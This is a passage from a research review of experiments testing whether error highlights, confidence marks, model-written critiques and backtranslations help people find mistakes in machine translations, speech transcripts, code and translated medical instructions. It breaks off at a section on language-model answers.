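In *QE4PE*, only 3 of the 18 translators who had highlights agreed that these helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. All three were Italians from the slow group. Most of the 18 also denied that highlights had influenced their editing. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some stopped paying attention to them after noticing errors that the highlights had missed. Translators with oracle highlights were no more positive than the others. In *Smarter edits?*, five of the eight translators felt that highlights did not affect whether they noticed errors, although the group had fixed nearly 50% more planted errors with highlights than without.

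The translators' impressions make sense given what they saw. In *QE4PE*, the rise from 44% to 60% amounts to two more planted errors per person in 325 segments. xCOMET highlighted 12% of the text (very roughly 800 words), and translators without highlights would have left about three-quarters or more of that alone. Someone who sees hundreds of pointless highlights over two weeks, and is helped by two, will not remember the highlights as helpful. Even those two may not seem helpful, because a wrong number looks obvious once a translator is looking at it, and it is natural to assume one would have seen it anyway.

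Three of the eight translators in *Smarter edits?* thought highlights had slowed them down, mainly because they had to examine and delete wrong ones. Others said highlights on unfamiliar news topics made them doubt their own knowledge. These drawbacks matter even if they don't show up in average speed. The highlights prevented about one mistake per 400 words. A translator could reasonably think that too small a benefit to justify more tiresome work, but a client who would otherwise have published the mistake might well disagree.

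The quality scores in *Smarter edits?* varied too much to show whether highlights helped. Fixing one additional serious error would raise a translator's average for two texts by perhaps 3 points out of 100, but the eight translators' scores differed by much more than that even without highlights.

### What suggested corrections add

Translators liked the suggested corrections far better. Six of the eight thought the suggestions made them faster, seven thought they improved the final translation, and seven said they helped detect errors. But measured speed and quality were about the same as in the other conditions, and the translators fixed 27 planted errors instead of 29, a difference that could easily be chance.

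Perhaps the suggestions mainly made the work more pleasant. When a correct word is highlighted, the translator is left wondering why. A suggestion shows a specific replacement, so the translator can quickly reject it. Van Tellingen and colleagues found that translators saw unnecessary suggestions as alternative wordings but unnecessary highlights as distractions. Some said the suggestions gave them ideas. Translators accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, but individual rates ranged from 27% to 77%.

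Suggestions should be especially useful for omissions. If a "no" is missing, a highlight can only mark the words around the gap, but a suggested correction can put the word back. Suggestions also make it easy, however, to accept a change without thinking about it. A wrong highlight wastes some of the translator's time, while a fluent but wrong suggestion can add an error to a sentence that had none. The acceptance rates count good and bad suggestions together, so they don't show how often suggestions added errors.

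The ratings are also a poor guide to which highlights are accurate. Translators rated xTower's highlights as significantly more accurate than xCOMET's, but xCOMET's more closely matched the changes translators made when working without help. xCOMET sometimes highlighted single letters or parts of words, which look like mistakes by the program even when they are in the right place. xTower's highlights marked the differences between two readable versions of the sentence, so they may have been easier to interpret.

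### Tools that combine several kinds of help

Two reports on complete editing tools are more favourable, but neither isolates the effect of highlights. Nine people who held degrees in German or had studied it tested *IntelliCAT*, which offers quality scores, error highlights, suggested replacements and automatic formatting. On average, they finished a short English–German document in 556 seconds with all these features and 688 seconds with only the machine translation, a statistically significant saving of 19%.

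The formatting alone could explain the saving of 132 seconds. Each document had 18 to 22 pieces of formatting, such as bold text and footnotes, which the full tool copied into the translation automatically. Without it, participants had to do this by hand. The saving is less than seven seconds for each piece. The user test measured only time, so it also doesn't show whether the faster translations were as good. Eight of the nine participants found the quality signals useful for proofreading, which is much more positive than the professionals were about highlights in the other experiments.

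A separate calculation in the same paper shows that suggested corrections help more when the words are flagged more accurately. The developers automatically replaced each flagged word with the program's first suggestion and measured how much editing the result would still need to match a reference translation. The figure fell from 31.4% to 29.0% when their own system flagged the words. With the correct labels and the same suggestion model, it fell to 24.3%, an improvement about three times as large.

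Wasti, Hung and colleagues (*TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, 2025) asked 12 volunteers to annotate and correct translations in a spreadsheet and in three versions of their own tool. One version had no error marks, one had marks from xCOMET, and one had marks with explanations from GPT-4o. Participants rated the mental demand at about 4.1 out of 10 with the spreadsheet, 4.2 with the unmarked tool, 2.9 with xCOMET and 2.7 with GPT-4o. The difference between the spreadsheet and the GPT-4o version was statistically significant, but it reflects the combined effect of a new interface, error marks and explanations.

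Comparing the versions of the tool with each other is more informative. In that comparison, the marks seem to have made the task less demanding, although frustration hardly changed. But part of the task was to mark errors, so marks already in the text reduced the work whether or not they were right. Each participant also handled only two sentences per condition, and Wasti and colleagues didn't measure how many errors anyone found.

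## Experiments with speech transcripts and computer code

The translation experiments had too few known errors to show clearly whether highlights make people overlook unhighlighted errors. This is easier to study with speech recognition, because if people read a prepared text aloud, a program can find every error by comparing the transcript with the text.

### Underlining doubtful words in dictation

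In 2008, Vertanen and Kristensson reported such an experiment in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*. Sixteen people each dictated 40 paragraphs of about 20 words. The original text then disappeared, and they clicked on every error they could find in the transcript. The software corrected each error as soon as someone clicked on it, so the researchers could measure the time spent finding errors without including typing.

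For half of the paragraphs, the screen underlined words in red if the recogniser had given them a low probability, using a stronger red for lower probabilities. It showed an underlined gap where a word was probably missing.

| | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Found, among errors with visible underlining | 81% | 92% |
| Found, among errors without it | 82% | 71% |
| Found, among all errors | 81% | 84% |
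| Time per paragraph | 9.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

The left column gives the detection rates for the same kinds of error without underlining. People found both kinds equally well without it, so the 71% can't be due to the unmarked errors being harder to find. The rise to 92% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the fall to 71% was not (p = 0.085). Each person encountered only about 13 unmarked errors per condition, so the fall amounts to one or two extra misses per person. The overall differences in detection and time were not significant either.

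These rates fit the formula for D from the theory section if the signal's recall was about 62%. At that recall, detection of unmarked errors could have fallen to 63% before the underlining did net harm. With a recall of 50%, the same behaviour would have given a D of 0.815, almost the same as without underlining.

Only about 40% of the underlined words were wrong, if the error rates that Vertanen and Kristensson report are shares of all words. But people clicked on correct words slightly less often with underlining than without it. They had just spoken the sentence, so they could usually remember that a wrongly underlined word was correct.

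### Correcting a live transcript

Speech recognition has become far more accurate since 2008, but its confidence scores are still a poor guide to errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine current recognisers on English recordings. Precision ranged from 41% to 55% and recall from 36% to 64%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text. They also excluded missing words, which have no confidence score.

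The same researchers asked 36 native German speakers to correct three transcripts of three-minute recordings, in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Participants edited while the recording played and could not replay it. Each participant corrected one transcript without underlining, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one with 13% to 21% underlined. They removed 47%, 48% and 45% of the errors respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

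Kuhn and colleagues don't give separate detection rates for marked and unmarked errors. They report that when the screen underlined few words, the odds of an edit were 2.6 times as high for text with underlining as for text without it. When the screen underlined many words, the odds were not significantly higher. As in translation, people would have made some of those edits anyway, because the underlined words were more often wrong.

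The live format may have made it hard for any signal to help. The recordings in this collection average 466 words, which means about 28 errors in three minutes, or one every six or seven seconds. Someone retyping one word may miss the next error. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes groups who corrected live captions together without any such signal. They reduced the error rate only from 9.3% to 6.2%, and 31 participants described the task as stressful or demanding.

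Kuhn and colleagues think the scores wouldn't help people who correct transcripts at their own pace either, but they didn't test this. *CAST* (2026) timed fifteen professional captioners as they edited automatic television captions, but it compared two speech recognisers rather than testing confidence marks.

Of the 36 participants, 18 preferred the version with few underlined words, 16 the version with none and 4 the version with many. Some must have chosen more than one version. Of the 16 who commented on the underlining, 10 found it irritating and 7 said they had started to ignore it.

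Comparing several recognisers may give a more accurate signal. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* divides the words of medical transcripts into three groups by how strongly the recognisers agree. The error rate was 56.3% in the group with the least agreement, 17.2% in the middle group and 0.6% in the group with the most. The first group contained only 2.8% of the words but, by these figures, about a quarter of the errors. Flagging the middle group as well would catch about 93% of the errors, but a reader would have to check 29% of the words, and four out of five flags would be false. The study didn't test whether the flags help people correct transcripts.

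Some errors also look normal on the page. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found two wrong place names even in the most accurate transcript it examined, and concluded that human checkers would find many of the errors very hard to spot. A wrong village name can fit a police interview as well as the right one. A checker who doesn't know the case would notice the error only by replaying the audio, and has no reason to replay it unless something marks the name.

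### Improbable code and code that needs changing

Unlike translators and transcribers, programmers can run the code to see whether it works. But the code may fail without showing where the fault is, and highlights could help them find it.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers at a technology company three short tasks. OpenAI's Codex model had written a faulty solution to each task, and participants had ten minutes to correct it. They could run a set of tests at any time. Each participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on words and symbols to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on those a programmer was likely to edit.

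To make the likely-edit highlights, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same solutions, with six working on each task. The highlights marked whatever at least four of the six had changed, so they were oracle highlights, like those in *QE4PE*. The researchers chose the probability threshold so that both types of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

| | No highlights | Improbable code | Likely edits |
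|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003). They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). They added significantly less code with likely-edit highlights than with none. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

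The average times understate the effect because anyone who ran out of time is counted as taking ten minutes. People who finished took about seven and a half minutes on average, both with likely-edit highlights and with no highlights. The gain came from more people finishing, roughly 17 out of 30 with likely-edit highlights compared with 9 with none.

The two signals differ because a low probability may only mean that several continuations would work, as with synonyms in translation. This can happen when Codex names a variable or begins a loop. The probability highlights therefore fell on correct words such as "def", "class" and "return". They also missed obvious errors when Codex answered one task in something close to Ruby instead of the required programming language, Python. Once a program has begun in Ruby, more Ruby is the probable continuation, so only the likely-edit highlights marked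 errors such as the keyword "end".

The probability signal barely predicted which parts of the code programmers would edit. Without highlights, they changed 21% of all the words and symbols in the code, 23% of those the probability signal would have marked, and 47% of those the likely-edit signal would have marked. When the highlights were visible, the share changed rose to 26% for the probability signal and 65% for the likely-edit signal.

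In *QE4PE*, by contrast, the uncertainty signal, which compared repeated runs, did pick out words that translators were more likely to change. The code experiment also used a loose threshold. To mark as much code as the other signal, the researchers had to highlight everything with a probability below 69%, including many words to which the model gave a much higher probability than any alternative. A stricter threshold might have worked better.

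Good highlights may also have encouraged some programmers to stop too soon. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, deleting the one highlighted zero made the program pass every test, but it failed in a rare case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted this version, compared with two of eleven without highlights and three of ten with probability highlights. Those with likely-edit highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 and 9.1 minutes in the other two groups. Only two or three people in each group submitted it, so this is weak evidence of over-reliance.

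Programmers gave even the likely-edit highlights a neutral rating for usefulness. Some said they didn't know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line. *HiLDe* (2025) addresses this by showing alternatives to uncertain code and explaining what each would change. The likely-edit highlights also required people to correct the same program first. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) instead compares faulty programs with their repaired versions to learn which lines and symbols are likely to need changing. *Code-MUE* (2026) measures uncertainty from what generated programs do when they run, because changing a single symbol can completely change the result.

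### Error comments written by a model

A language model can also explain possible errors in written comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to comment on faulty code, against paid reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did, even though the contractors were supposed to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

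The researchers also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. On code with naturally occurring bugs, these reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

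McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a second rater saw its criticism, that rater substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters who saw no criticism. But the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. These were probably worse than average, so the comparison doesn't show how much the criticism itself helped people notice flaws.

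*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result. In this study, 29 professional developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some of these were bugs, but most were faults such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The developers started each review with no comments, with comments from GPT-4, or with a perfect review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written the perfect review but presented it as automatic. The analysis covers 24 reviews for each starting condition.

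| | No comments | GPT-4's comments | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's comments led to longer reviews but didn't help developers find more of the planted problems. Two other developers judged the additional problems GPT-4 reported to be less serious than the planted ones. GPT-4 had missed, for example, a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8. Developers still kept 89% of the problems it reported.

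GPT-4 had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers kept all of those correct comments, they found only 14% of the problems GPT-4 had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). If they kept 89% of them, they found 22%. Both rates are far below the 50% that developers found without help, although the calculation mixes medians with averages. The missed problems may also have been harder for people to find. Comparing how often unaided developers found those same problems would show how much of the decline the comments caused.

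Developers who began with GPT-4's comments also seem to have looked at less of the code. Their reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written without help. Attention seems to have narrowed more here than in the translation experiments. This may be because a developer can submit a finished-looking review without reading much further, while a translator still has to work through every sentence.

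Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, and developers who accept most comments should find more problems if the comments identify more. The time result is less likely to be out of date, because even the perfect review didn't make developers faster. However, times varied too much for any difference to be significant, and the researchers excluded 13 of the 72 measurements as errors.

Newer models still report false problems and miss real ones. In *Secure Coding with AI*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four types of security flaw in a harmless line of code that only prints a message. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers' detection rate for planted bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong interpolation method, but all five reviews by Claude raised an irrelevant concern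 about sorting and declared the code correct. A developer who trusted such a review would waste time on the false alarm and miss the bug.

### What checking costs

Quality scores and error highlights should save the most time when errors are hard to find and flagged text is easy to check. This explains some of the differences between the experiments.

| Task | Finding errors unaided | Checking a flag | Result |
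|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Reading 20 words, about 9 seconds | Remembering what one said | More marked errors found, no time saved |
| Live transcript | Listening and reading at once | Impossible once the word has passed | No gain |
| Faulty code, likely edits marked | Often more than 10 minutes of work | Changing the code and running a test | More people finished |
| Faulty code, improbable words marked | The same | The same | No gain |
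| Code review | About 40 minutes of reading | Reading the comment and the code it refers to | No time saved |

In dictation there was almost no time to save. Marking likely edits in code helped because debugging was slow and programmers could test a suspected fault immediately. In code review, developers still have to understand the program when they are given comments. Those given a perfect review, which listed only four problems on average, spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who started without one.

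The effort of checking can't fully explain the results, because programmers could run the same tests with both kinds of highlight, but only one kind helped. It also explains how long people take better than whether they find the errors. The dictation experiment suggests that people can neglect unmarked text even when reading it takes only seconds.

Running a test can also miss a defect if the person chooses the wrong test. Someone who reruns the example supplied with the task, for instance, may become more confident in code that is still wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants worked on 71 tasks where the AI agent's work had a hidden defect. They did an additional check in 65 of these tasks, but only 40 of the checks were relevant to the defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 tasks.

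Explanations can make flags faster to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines conventional programs that scan code for bugs and produce many false alarms. It reports that explanations from a language model cut the average time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3, and that even partly inaccurate explanations helped. But additional material can also slow people down. In a randomised trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when they could see AI-proposed corrections, and hiding the corrections removed the delay.

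None of these experiments varied only the effort of checking while keeping the signal the same. Transcripts would suit such a test because the software can let people replay a word by clicking on it. In a three-minute recording with 4% of its words underlined, replaying four seconds around each underlined word would take about 75 seconds, less than half the time it takes to hear the whole recording. But if the underlining were only as accurate as Kuhn and colleagues measured, people who checked only those words would still miss about half of the errors.

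## Experiments with people who cannot read the translation

People who translate a message into a language they don't know can't check or correct the result, unlike programmers, who can run the code, or transcribers, who can replay the recording. They can only use the translation, discard it, or ask someone who knows both languages. A signal can help them choose by separating usable translations from unusable ones, even if it doesn't show where the errors are.

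In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 museum visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors read her messages alongside an English translation and chose which of two photos matched. In one message she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English version began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the right photo significantly less often when an error was misleading, but their confidence didn't fall detectably. Those with no Spanish didn't notice clumsy English. After losing points to a misleading error, visitors more often tried to compare the Spanish with the English, but this helped little if they didn't know Spanish.

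### Physicians and discharge instructions

In the main experiments, participants could read the original but not the translation. In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, 65 physicians judged Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from discharge instructions, first without help and then with either one of three QE labels or a backtranslation. Bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They considered nine to be at least a moderate clinical risk.

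| QE label | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Preserves only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A physician who handed over only the translations labeled "consistent" would have been right 19 times out of 28, compared with 15 if they had handed over everything. But two of the nine risky translations would still have reached the patient. If the physician had also handed over translations with the middle label, seven of the nine would have.

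The labels raised confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6 (p = 0.03), on a scale that seems to run from −100 to 100. With backtranslation, it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6 (p = 0.7). The group with labels finished 11 points ahead of the other group (p < 0.001), but it had led by 3.3 points in the first round, so the labels' real advantage was 7.7 points. Some of that advantage may come from physicians feeling surer of decisions they would have made anyway.

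Backtranslation did much better on the dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues list these six risky sentences, with the share of physicians who made the right decision:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk | With QE label | With backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 23% | 80% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 43% | 71% |
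| Surgeons draining the patient's knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

The averages are 46% with labels and 87% with backtranslation. They cover all three of the most dangerous translations but only three of the six that posed a moderate risk, so the gap over all nine may be smaller.

It is understandable that physicians trusted the labels, since both high-risk translations carried the middle one, "retains most of the meaning", which sounds like a recommendation. The epilepsy sentence carried the worst label, but a fifth of the physicians would still have given it to the patient.

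Backtranslation scored poorly overall because physicians who saw it did worse than the label group on the adequate translations. They did worse because a physician can't tell whether clumsy wording was already in the Chinese or was introduced when it was translated back into English. In one example from the survey, the original sentence gave the reason for the patient's hospital stay as "a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed", and the backtranslation read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection."

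Confidence-weighted accuracy penalizes withholding a good translation as much as handing over a dangerous one. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, so withholding a sentence would only deprive the patient of a written reminder. A wrong antibiotic dose could do far more harm. Judged by the risk to patients, backtranslation was probably the better aid, although it scored worse on the main measure.

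The advantage of backtranslation over labels depends on how common harmful errors are, and these sentences were unusually error-prone. Mehandru and colleagues report that 32% of their sentences posed at least a moderate risk, and they cite an earlier study in which 8% of Chinese sentences from Google Translate risked significant harm. At that 8% rate, 80 of 1,000 ordinary sentences would be harmful. If the averages above held, physicians would stop about 37 of them with labels and 70 with backtranslation. The benefit of stopping 33 more harmful translations would have to outweigh the harm of withholding more good translations among the other 920.

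The experiment covers only one language pair and one translation system. Afterwards, the label group gave a rating of 2.6 out of 5 for its confidence in using the quality estimation system at work. The backtranslation group gave only 1.6, but it seems to have been asked about Google Translate, whose mistakes it had just been reading.

### Four kinds of help

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Ten were good and ten were bad, according to bilingual annotators. Participants judged each translation without help and then immediately again with one of four aids, with 18 people per aid:

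- xCOMET's error highlights on the Spanish text
- a written assessment by Llama 3, a language model, in fewer than three sentences
- a backtranslation by Google Translate
- a table of questions and answers.

The table is produced by a method that the same researchers describe in *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). A language model extracts the facts in the English sentence and writes questions about them. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Suppose the original mentions "very mild symptoms" and the translator turns "mild" into the Spanish for "severe". The question "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" would get two different answers. The table shows matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue.

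| Aid | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 7.8% |

Highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve accuracy, but their gain of 5.4 percentage points was close to the written assessment's significant gain of 5.9. Backtranslation and the tables improved accuracy by about twice as much. Backtranslation's gain was slightly larger, but the tables had the highest final score, mainly because the people who used them were more accurate from the start.

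The significance tests that compare one aid with another also overstate the evidence for a difference. Their standard errors are calculated as if the 360 decisions in each group were independent, but those decisions came from 18 people. If each person counts once, as in the paper's confidence intervals, the tables' advantage over the written assessment could easily be chance (p is roughly 0.15), and their advantage over the highlights is only just significant (p is roughly 0.04).

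People corrected about 19% of decisions with each of the written assessment, backtranslation and the tables. The aids differed in how many right decisions people changed to wrong ones, and this difference is clearer when good and bad translations are considered separately.

| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
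| Written assessment | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

On bad translations, the written assessment helped people almost as much as the tables did, but it also led them to reject more good ones. Its users' right decisions rose from 95 to 123 out of 180 on bad translations and fell from 131 to 124 on good ones. With backtranslation, right decisions rose by 21 on each kind. In signal detection terms, the written assessment worked largely by lowering the cutoff for rejecting a translation, while backtranslation raised sensitivity, the ability to tell good translations from bad.

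Backtranslation did better here than in the physicians' experiment, where it did little for overall accuracy. The materials may explain the difference. Ki and colleagues started from professional Spanish translations and had GPT-4o alter some of them, for instance by reversing a meaning or leaving out a word. A professional translation probably changes little when translated back from Spanish, so an added error stands out. Google's Chinese version of a discharge note comes back with many small oddities, only some of which matter. The tables had a further advantage because the researchers had tuned the method on the same collection that supplied the 20 test sentences.

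Even under these conditions, people with the tables would have shared 31% of the bad translations.

### Confidence without better translations

An earlier experiment seems to contradict both results. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers used machine translation to write requests, such as a note to a hotel, in Czech or Estonian. They couldn't read the translation, but they could reword the English and see how it changed. The screen showed various combinations of backtranslation, suggested paraphrases and highlights. Native speakers rated the final translations from 1 to 5.

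With backtranslation alone, participants rated their confidence in the translation at 4.15 out of 5. The paper gives 3.61 for people with no aid, but this must be a copying mistake, because the whole row of results is identical to the row for paraphrases, yet the paper marks the two confidence scores as significantly different. Based on the average over all conditions, confidence without any aid was about 3.1, so backtranslation raised it by about one point. Translation quality did not differ significantly, at 4.24 with backtranslation and about 4.2 without any aid.

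Rewording explains part of this. In about a third of cases, participants tried at least one complete version before settling on another. With backtranslation alone, the final translation matched their English 0.33 points better than the earlier one had. But the English had drifted 0.24 points from the intended message, so the net gain was small. One participant wrote "English language" instead of "English", which stopped the system from using the Czech word for an Englishman. Another replaced "has expired" with "out of date", and the Czech then described an identity card as obsolete.

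These results are compatible with those of the other two experiments, which measured something different. Physicians and neighbours had to tell good translations from bad in a fixed set, about half of which were bad. Here the translations averaged more than 4 out of 5 with every aid, so most of the extra confidence was probably justified. However, participants' confidence was only weakly correlated with translation quality (0.14 across all conditions), and the study doesn't show whether backtranslation also made people more confident in the bad translations.

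There may be more to gain when the translation system is weaker. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2019), eight Czech speakers wrote German with a mediocre system and a backtranslation. The average rating improved from 3.85 for the first complete versions to 2.77 for the last, on a scale where 1 is best. However, 24% of the translations they accepted got the worst possible rating. Nobody worked without backtranslation, and some of the first versions may have contained typing errors that people would have corrected anyway.

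### Verdicts and material to compare

Ki and colleagues conclude that aids that let people compare the original with the translation work better than aids that judge the translation. Their data give this some support, since the two comparison aids gained about 11 points and the two that give verdicts gained 5 or 6. Someone reading a backtranslation can ignore a harmless oddity and react to a wrong dose, whereas someone given a verdict can only believe it or not.

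The physicians' experiment fits less well, because there the verdict did better on the overall measure. The question-and-answer tables provide material for comparison, but their colours also amount to a verdict on each answer, and one participant reported rechecking the sentence whenever an answer was blue. The tables might therefore work as highlights do, except that they mark English text whose meaning the user can check.

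That suggests a simpler reason why the highlights failed: people couldn't read the highlighted words. One participant called the highlights useless for this reason. People who used highlights also reported the highest mental burden, 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4 for every other aid.

The 2021 experiment partly tests whether highlights help when people can read the marked words, because it highlighted the English words that had probably caused the problems. The highlights didn't help. Quality with highlights alone was 4.13, and confidence was the lowest of any condition, at 2.84. But these highlights were very inaccurate, and making highlights readable is evidently not enough if they are usually in the wrong place. In tests on three of the translation systems, their F1 for wrong words was between 0.14 and 0.37.

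Nobody seems to have repeated either of the two main experiments. In the closest follow-up, participants could read the highlighted text, and the highlights were more accurate. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people English translations of French recordings. For each sentence, participants could accept the translation or spend points on a professional one. A program then tried to answer a question from the chosen text, and participants earned points if it succeeded. Fifteen people had no aid, 15 saw a transcript of the French, and 15 saw xCOMET's highlights on the English. xCOMET made these highlights with access to the correct English text, which it wouldn't have in practice.

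| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People with highlights got the most answers right but had the lowest score, because they spent points on too many professional translations. Han and colleagues regard this as over-reliance. The higher accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since the professional translations were always correct. Anyone who requested one for every sentence would have had perfect accuracy and no points.

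The fall in the average score, however, came entirely from people fluent in French, who averaged 71 points without help (five people) and 43 with highlights (four people). Participants with basic or intermediate French averaged about 35 points without help and 37 with highlights, and their accuracy was about 62% and 70%, respectively. So the highlights may have helped the people who most needed them, and did them no visible harm. The transcript helped intermediate speakers most and did nothing for those with basic French, who presumably couldn't understand much of it. All of these results are tentative because the groups were so small.

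The aids' accuracy could also explain their ranking in the experiment with the 20 Spanish translations, even if it makes no difference whether an aid gives a verdict or a comparison. In *AskQE*, Ki and colleagues calculated how often a program would make the right decision about medical translations if it relied only on each signal. It would be right 61.0% of the time with xCOMET's error marks, 68.9% with a score based on backtranslation, and 75.8% with a score based on questions and answers. People's accuracy with the corresponding aids was similar and followed the same order, at 64.7%, 71.6% and 76.5%.

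The resemblance may be partly accidental, because most of the medical translations seem to have been acceptable. One rule in the same test rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers, and it was right 74.2% of the time. The method generated only 3.4 questions per sentence on average, so this rule must have accepted nearly everything. A score of 75.8% is therefore hardly better than accepting every translation, and xCOMET's 61.0% may mainly reflect rejecting too many. The ranking could be different on a set where half the translations were bad, like the 20 Spanish sentences. Ki and colleagues don't report how often the highlights or the written assessments were right about those 20 sentences, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a verdict from the effect of a wrong verdict.

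People may still miss lost content when they can compare a translation with the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an original and a translation side by side. Some translations were easy to read but lost content, and others were more faithful. People rated the faithful versions higher for simple stories, but their ratings did not differ reliably for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Participants rated only general quality, so some may have noticed the losses and not minded them. Still, a discharge note full of drug names is closer to the difficult prose than to the stories, at least for a reader who isn't a physician.

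Backtranslation can also hide errors from even the most careful reader, because the system that translates back may repair them and turn a bad translation into perfect English. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites an early demonstration with the idiom "tit for tat". A question-and-answer table built on the same backtranslation would show matching answers and make the bad translation look even safer. It is unclear how often this happens, but backtranslations do reveal many errors. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a program translated English versions of Pali texts back into Pali and flagged the fifth whose backtranslations differed most from the originals. The flagged translations contained 67% of the major errors, although more than three-quarters of them had no major errors, and the sample had unusually many obvious problems.

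A QE system assesses the translation directly, without translating it back, so it could catch some of the errors that backtranslation hides. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two because QE labels improved decisions overall and backtranslation exposed more of the critical errors. But each physician saw only one of them, so it is unknown whether a reassuring label would make physicians ignore a worrying backtranslation.

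## Experiments with answers from language models

Someone who asks a chatbot a question in English can understand the answer without knowing whether it is true. To check it, they have to ask again, look elsewhere or work the problem out themselves. A signal of uncertainty could show them when checking is worth the effort.

### Coloured figures in search answers

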